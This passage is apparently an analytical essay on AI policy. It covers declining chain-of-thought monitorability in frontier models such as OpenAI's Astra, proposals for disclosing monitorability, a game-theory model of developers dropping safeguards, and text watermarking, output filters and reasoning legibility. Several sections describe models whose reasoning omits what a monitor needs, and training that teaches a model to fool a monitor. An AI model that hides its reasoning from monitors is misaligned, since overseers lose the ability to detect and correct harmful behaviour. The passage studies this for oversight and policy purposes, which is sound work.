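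Evidence from other companies suggests that the decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Davies and Bearman quote, calls monitoring "more challenging compared to past models", though it still describes the reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A shared cause such as better prediction could explain this, but so could several companies changing their architectures at once, which outsiders couldn't easily detect.

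Raschka doubts that looping contributed much to Astra's lower monitorability, which the system card mostly associates with shorter and less informative reasoning. A stronger model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people conclude that Sol is much less interpretable. This is a reasonable explanation for the shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Astra's reasoning was also less likely to contain incriminating information, since a short text can still include the one sentence a monitor needs.

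If better prediction is the main cause of unwritten reasoning, keeping a model's reasoning in writing requires a far larger sacrifice than avoiding one design. A developer can make up for not looping with perhaps a fifth more computation, but it can't forgo better prediction without giving up much of what makes a new model better than the last.

Additional training might avoid that choice. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model according to how much its reasoning helps a reader guess its output. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from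 models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

This lends some support to Pachocki's statement that developers can strengthen monitorability. But the reward doesn't remove a model's ability to reason without writing, and text that predicts an answer may still omit the reason for that answer. A test on a model like Astra would also need to measure any loss of accuracy from the extra training.

### Proposals for disclosure and accountability

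Much of the Astra dispute was about facts that OpenAI had and its critics didn't. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five indicators of monitorability. A first version of their paper circulated in July 2026, before the dispute. They chose the five from 21 candidates after scoring each for how informative it was, how easily outsiders could verify it, and how practical it would be to report. They also compared the proposal with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish.

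| Indicator | What it would show | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Whether the model still has to write out complex reasoning | Some developers have shared raw reasoning with the evaluator METR |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the reasoning | All three report evidence, but only Google DeepMind uses the proposed 0-to-4 scale |
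| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects what drove the answer | OpenAI and Anthropic report some tests, but no company reports a full set |
| Detection | How much harmful behavior the monitor misses | All three report results, from different tests |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps a monitor that already sees the model's actions | All three report comparisons, from different tests |

Access to architecture details is the indicator most relevant to recurrent depth. If a qualified evaluator could have confirmed how many times Astra's blocks run per token, nobody would have needed to rely on an anonymous source or on a ratio to an unpublished number. Developers have reason to resist giving this access because rivals could copy a leaked design. Davies and Bearman therefore limit it to qualified outsiders, such as governments and evaluators who work inside the companies. They quote Anthropic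 as generally willing to share architecture details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but worried about leaks.

Davies and Bearman expect that a company's reputation will suffer if it discloses a decline in monitorability, and that disclosure will reassure each company that its rivals are making the same sacrifices. They acknowledge that Astra does not fit the first claim well. OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew heavy scrutiny, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway. The second claim is harder to judge from Astra because there were no comparable figures from other companies.

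OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires some reporting. According to TNW, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Outsiders can use these samples to check the company's conclusions, but the samples become less useful as a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

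*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in *Lawfare* on November 18, begins with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It argues from a legal perspective that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Wildeford's point about the attack suggests why lawyers would care. When investigators have to establish what an AI agent was trying to do, and whether its developer could have foreseen it, the written reasoning may be some of the best evidence available.

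### Motive and imitation

The record on Astra is too thin to prove that a company will give up oversight for efficiency. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it used looping, outsiders don't know how much compute it saved, and nobody has shown how much of the decline in monitorability looping caused. OpenAI has also devoted a lot of compute to monitoring. Its overview describes a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools, and TNW puts OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20% of compute. If OpenAI cared only about efficiency, cutting this monitoring would have been an easier way to save compute.

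The reported limit on looping isn't good evidence of restraint either. *SMELT* found that two loops worked better than three or four, another team independently got the same result with models of up to 20 billion parameters, and Nanbeige's developers decided that a third loop wasn't worth the extra computation. A developer who cared only about efficiency might therefore also have stopped at twice the depth. To show that it gave something up to keep reasoning legible, OpenAI would have to publish a case in which more looping improved the model and it chose not to use it.

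Kahn mentions another possible commercial motive, which is that competitors would find it harder to train their own models on hidden reasoning. But OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1, so looping would add little protection.

Three months is too short to test the fear that rivals will imitate Astra, since a company that changed its architecture in September 2026 might not have released the resulting model yet. Earlier work also complicates any later claim that Astra set the precedent, because companies were already exploring looping for its own advantages. The basic idea dates from 2018, ByteDance had already released its looped Ouro models, Nanbeige's came out in July 2026, and the *SMELT* paper is dated three weeks before the report on Astra. Convincing evidence of imitation would be a developer that had avoided looping to protect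 monitorability and changed its policy because OpenAI had gone first. As long as companies keep their architectures secret, outsiders are unlikely to learn of such a decision unless someone leaks it.

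## Whether the costs lead developers to drop restrictions

The fear that rivals will copy Astra is one case of a broader argument, which applies equally to watermarks, filters and formats. It holds that competition pushes developers to drop restrictions, and it has four premises:

1. The restriction has a cost.
2. Customers notice the cost, or dislike the restriction itself.
3. The developer can drop the restriction without a larger loss.
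4. Rivals do not bear the same cost.

If all four are true, a developer that keeps the restriction loses business to one that doesn't. This argument is based on a fixed cost, but developers have sometimes lowered it instead of dropping the restriction.

### Two developers and one restriction

Suppose two developers each earn 100 when neither uses a restriction. The restriction costs a developer 2 in computing. If only one developer uses it, customers worth 10 move to the other. Each developer that uses it also makes the public a little more willing to trust AI products, which is worth 3 to each of them.

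If both developers use the restriction, each earns 100 − 2 + 3 + 3, or 104. If only one drops it, that developer earns 113 and the other earns 91. If both drop it, each earns 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns 9 more by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both drop it than if both keep it.

The table shows one developer's earnings in this situation and after two possible changes. In one, the developer expects to pay a fine of 15 for dropping the restriction. In the other, keeping the restriction brings a private benefit of 12, perhaps from business customers who want it.

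| What the developers do | No duty or private benefit | Fine of 15 | Private benefit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 104 | 104 | 116 |
| This one keeps it, the rival drops it | 91 | 91 | 103 |
| This one drops it, the rival keeps it | 113 | 98 | 113 |
| Both drop it | 100 | 85 | 100 |

With either change, a developer earns more by keeping the restriction, whatever its rival does. The fine or benefit has to exceed 9, so a fine of 15 with a 50% chance of enforcement would not be enough. If the law applies to only one of the two developers, that developer keeps the restriction and earns 91 while its rival earns 113. The regulated developer then has a strong reason to lobby against the law.

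Most of the gain from dropping the restriction comes from the customers who move. Cutting the computing cost from 2 to zero lowers the gain only from 9 to 7. If no customers moved, keeping the restriction would be profitable even without a law requiring it, because the added trust is worth more than the computing cost.

Real developers also compete year after year, so each could keep the restriction for as long as the other does. A developer that dropped it would then gain 9 once and lose 4 in every later year, so its losses would exceed the gain after three later years. But this only works if each developer can see whether the other has kept the restriction. Anyone can test how often a rival's model refuses requests, but may not be able to find out its architecture.

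### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI's handling of its text watermark is the documented case that best fits the argument that costs lead developers to drop restrictions. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had built a watermark for ChatGPT and a tool to detect it, but had released neither. According to The Verge's summary of the report, *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the system had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over whether to release it, which seemed responsible but could hurt revenue. OpenAI had reportedly found that the watermark did not affect the quality of the text.

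Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the *Journal*'s figures from internal documents. In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

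The two surveys suggest why a popular measure can still be bad for business. A watermark exposes the people who use the product, while much of its benefit goes to teachers, editors and readers, who may not be OpenAI's customers. Users object to being detected, so they would object just as much to a watermark that left every answer unchanged, and tests of accuracy or writing quality would not measure this objection.

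The 30% figure is a poor forecast of lost revenue. People often don't do what they say in surveys, and "less" could mean a small cut or a large one. If those users each cut their use by a third, total use would fall by about 10%. If they only stopped asking for help with essays, the company might lose very little.

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an August 4, 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it wrote that it had put images, audio and video first because many people consider them riskier. It called the text watermark highly accurate but easy for a determined person to defeat, and worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. It also pointed out that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them across a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000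 of every million human-written essays.

These are serious objections, and they overlap with the users' fear of false accusations. The update does not mention the survey or lost business. The documents establish that OpenAI knew about the commercial risk, and according to press reports, people inside the company weighed it. It is reasonable to infer that this risk decided the matter, but the evidence does not establish it. Willison reached a similar conclusion about the market as a whole. He considered watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" because people who want to cheat can switch to an unmarked model.

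Google made the opposite choice. By October 2024 it had put SynthID-Text into Gemini, before any European requirement to do so took effect. Google found no significant change in users' ratings in a live trial, but readers can't see the watermark, so the ratings could not have shown whether users disliked detection. Google may also gain more than OpenAI from recognizing machine-written text, because its search engine has to rank it. That would be a private benefit like the one in the example, but it is a guess about Google's motives.

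Google's decision also makes it less likely that competition alone explains OpenAI's. After October 2024, one of OpenAI's largest rivals had a watermark, but OpenAI waited two more years. Other rivals still had no watermark, though, so OpenAI's users could have switched to one of them.

### What marking laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, about two weeks after the European Commission published guidelines on it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be reliable and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, 2025). That leaves some room for short answers and code, which offer few choices for embedding a watermark. The maximum fine is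 €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

Companies can voluntarily sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports about 190 signatories, including Anthropic and several other major model providers, and OpenAI has also made commitments under the code.

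The Act also has a duty for those who publish AI-generated text, which is narrower than its marking duty. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, publishers generally have to disclose AI-generated text only when it informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A company whose employees edit all its articles may therefore not have to tell readers that the text is AI-generated, even though the model's provider still has to mark it.

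China's labeling rules have applied since September 1, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes a national standard that requires explicit labels on text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. The rules also require hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, but only encourage watermarks in the content itself. A visible notice next to an answer doesn't change which words the model chooses, so it doesn't affect accuracy the way a green list can.

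California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European duty, but it covers only images, video and audio. The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content, as the think tank CEPA notes.

| Jurisdiction | In effect since | Does it cover text? | What it requires for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2, 2026 | Yes | A machine-readable mark, where technically feasible |
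| China | September 1, 2025 | Yes | A visible label, plus metadata in files |
| California | August 2, 2026 | No | Nothing |
| United States (federal) | No such law | No | Nothing |

The European duty applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, so it removes much, but not all, of the advantage of leaving output unmarked there. As InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) points out, people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves control how it samples, so they can leave out any watermark the sampling software would add.

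The law also does little to protect the quality of marked text. In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that assessed text-marking techniques for effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. None of these measures whether marking makes the model's answers worse. Competition for customers still gives developers a reason to choose a watermark that does little harm to the answers.

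### Two responses to the same duty

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a text watermark to comply with the AI Act. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, not the green list that InfoQ describes. Anthropic says the method has a negligible effect on speed, uses no extra tokens and did not affect content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but it gives no accuracy figures.

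Claude's watermark applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", so its use outside Europe may not be as voluntary as it looks. Anthropic planned to keep evaluating other approaches. By November, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covered 18 models, including some released before the law took effect. With a few exceptions, it also covered those models when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

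According to the announcement, watermarks would not be specific to Claude, because other major developers had signed the same code. Customers thinking of leaving would therefore have fewer rivals without watermarks to switch to, and the existence of such a rival was the condition in OpenAI's survey.

凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a *Business Insider* report, describes dozens of people posting that they had canceled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, canceled a plan that starts at $100 a month. Villarroya worried that the mark would remain on text Claude had only translated or spell-checked, which could cause trouble in places with strict rules on AI. Others didn't want a lasting mark on work for clients. Anthropic said it had seen no increase in cancellations.

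This is the best available check on the 2023 survey, because Anthropic was marking text worldwide when OpenAI was not. It suggests that far fewer people leave than say they might. But Anthropic has an interest in playing down the reaction, and it made its statement within days of the announcement, when few users could have received much marked text. A few dozen posts are also weak evidence of how many people left without posting.

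Some critics did care about quality. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objected that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where the text came from. A distortion-free watermark largely meets that objection if it works as intended, but it does not address Villarroya's.

OpenAI followed on October 5 with a more limited plan. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents its watermark, textGrain, as a response to the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex would start marking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default. OpenAI said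 it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and that the regional approach would give it room to learn.

OpenAI therefore marks ChatGPT's text where the law requires it and leaves it unmarked elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the legal duty changed its behavior, but weaker evidence about why it leaves other text unmarked. Fear of losing users would explain that, but so would OpenAI's stated doubts about how well detection works. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, and the detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics.

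OpenAI has been much more willing to mark images than text. It began adding provenance metadata to images from DALL·E 3 in early 2024, long before Article 50 applied. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that it added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Neither step was limited to Europe. Besides the greater risk that OpenAI cited, another reason may be that people mind less if others can tell that an AI made a picture than if they can tell that it wrote an essay, but OpenAI hasn't published a survey on that.

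OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors to approved organizations. OpenAI cites the risk of errors. The restriction also makes a watermark less threatening to users, because a client or employer can't paste in a document and check it. But it reduces the watermark's intended public benefit. Anthropic's list of eligible organizations includes schools and universities, so students have less protection than other users.

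Some customers may want the marks. Borak (2026), in *Anthropic’s new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, suggests that the marks could help businesses meet their own obligations under the Act. Anthropic offers its detector to companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply, and OpenAI describes its worldwide option as a way for customers to decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations. Customers benefit in this way only because of the law, so the benefit would probably disappear if the EU repealed the duty.

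### Why developers kept their filters

Competition seems to put more pressure on developers to drop output filters than to drop watermarks. Filters use computing power, customers encounter their mistakes directly, and some rivals refuse far fewer harmless requests. Yet Anthropic kept its filters and cut their estimated overhead from 23.7% to about 1%, and Google appears to have added or tightened a filter in 2026.

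The best-documented reason companies use these safeguards is that they had promised to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology and added safeguards. Both companies gave their frameworks as the reason for the safeguards.

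Governments also press developers to keep restrictions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine those that don't. The Act doesn't name output filters, but a developer that removed one would have to explain what had replaced it.

Liability is a plausible motive for keeping restrictions, though companies rarely discuss it in public. A false refusal might lose a developer one subscription, while an attack carried out with its model's help could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a general loss of customers. Suppose such an attack would cost the company $10 billion, and a filter lowers the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The filter would save an average of $50 million a year. If the company spends $1 billion a year running its models, a filter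 with a 1% overhead costs $10 million, well below that saving. A filter with a 23.7% overhead costs $237 million, so the company would need other reasons to keep it.

The figures are invented, but they show why a company might work to make a filter cheaper even if it doesn't intend to remove it. They also show a limit to relying on self-interest, because the company counts only its own losses, and a serious attack would harm many people it would never have to compensate.

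### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

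Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might likewise depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

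The arguments for these clauses concern risk as well as lost business. Suppose a filter stops 100 people a year from getting dangerous help. If a rival offers an equally capable model without a filter, and 90 of those people use it instead, the filter prevents only 10 cases a year, but its false refusals and computing costs stay the same. A developer that cared only about safety could decide its effort would do more good elsewhere.

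But a developer worried about market share would cite the same facts. OpenAI's conditions help to distinguish the two motives, because outsiders can check whether the company made a public announcement, but outsiders can't easily check its judgment that the overall risk has not increased. The clauses also work badly if several developers adopt them, since one company could use another's decision to relax its safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

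The wording shows that developers foresaw competitive pressure and kept the option of responding to it, but not that any of them removed a filter for that reason. Companies also sometimes rewrite these frameworks, so a condition in one version may not be in the next.

### Formats as a product

Customers ask for format restrictions because their software depends on them. When OpenAI introduced guaranteed JSON formats in August 2024, it advertised the restriction as an improvement, reporting that its new model scored 100% in its tests of following complex formats, while an older model scored less than 40%. A developer gains more from offering this restriction than it loses, and would lose business if it dropped the feature.

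Customer demand for formats is weak evidence that they are harmless, because customers may not notice wrong answers in a valid format. The demand is also for short, machine-readable answers. Few customers want a long template governing how the model reasons, so an auditor who wanted one couldn't count on the same commercial support.

### The value of readable reasoning

Readable reasoning can also be a selling point. Suppose a model keeps failing at a task because it stops before it has checked every item in a list. A user who can read the chain of thought quickly sees this and raises the token limit. A user who sees only the answer has to guess whether the problem is the instructions, the token limit or the model's ability. A model with readable reasoning may therefore be more useful than one without it, even if it scores slightly lower on benchmarks.

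Developers have acted as if readability has some value. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower coding scores to keep R1's reasoning in one language, and it removed reasoning with mixed languages and long paragraphs from some of the data it used for later training. When Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in May 2025, developers who used the model complained that they could no longer find out why their prompts failed. These complaints show that some customers want to see the reasoning, but not how many do or how much they would pay for it.

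Rivals value the same text because they can train their own models on it. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying frontier models, including their reasoning steps, in this way. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

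Hiding a model's chain of thought from customers could help keep it informative for overseers inside the company, as well as protect it from competitors. OpenAI argued that a chain of thought is useful for oversight only if the company doesn't train it to please users or follow content policies. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things the company wouldn't want to publish.

A developer can show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full, legible text for its own monitors. But hiding the reasoning weakens the commercial case for keeping it legible. Business customers complain about the cost of frontier models, Kahn writes, so developers have an incentive to use methods that make reasoning shorter or cheaper. One such method, Prefix Sliding, keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards much of the text in between.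 A developer could still log the discarded text for its monitors, but customers couldn't tell whether it did.

If a model's raw reasoning became harder to follow, the summary shown to customers could still be clear. Customers would then notice the lower price but not that the reasoning was less legible, and the developer's main remaining commercial reason to keep it legible would be its own need to debug and monitor its models.
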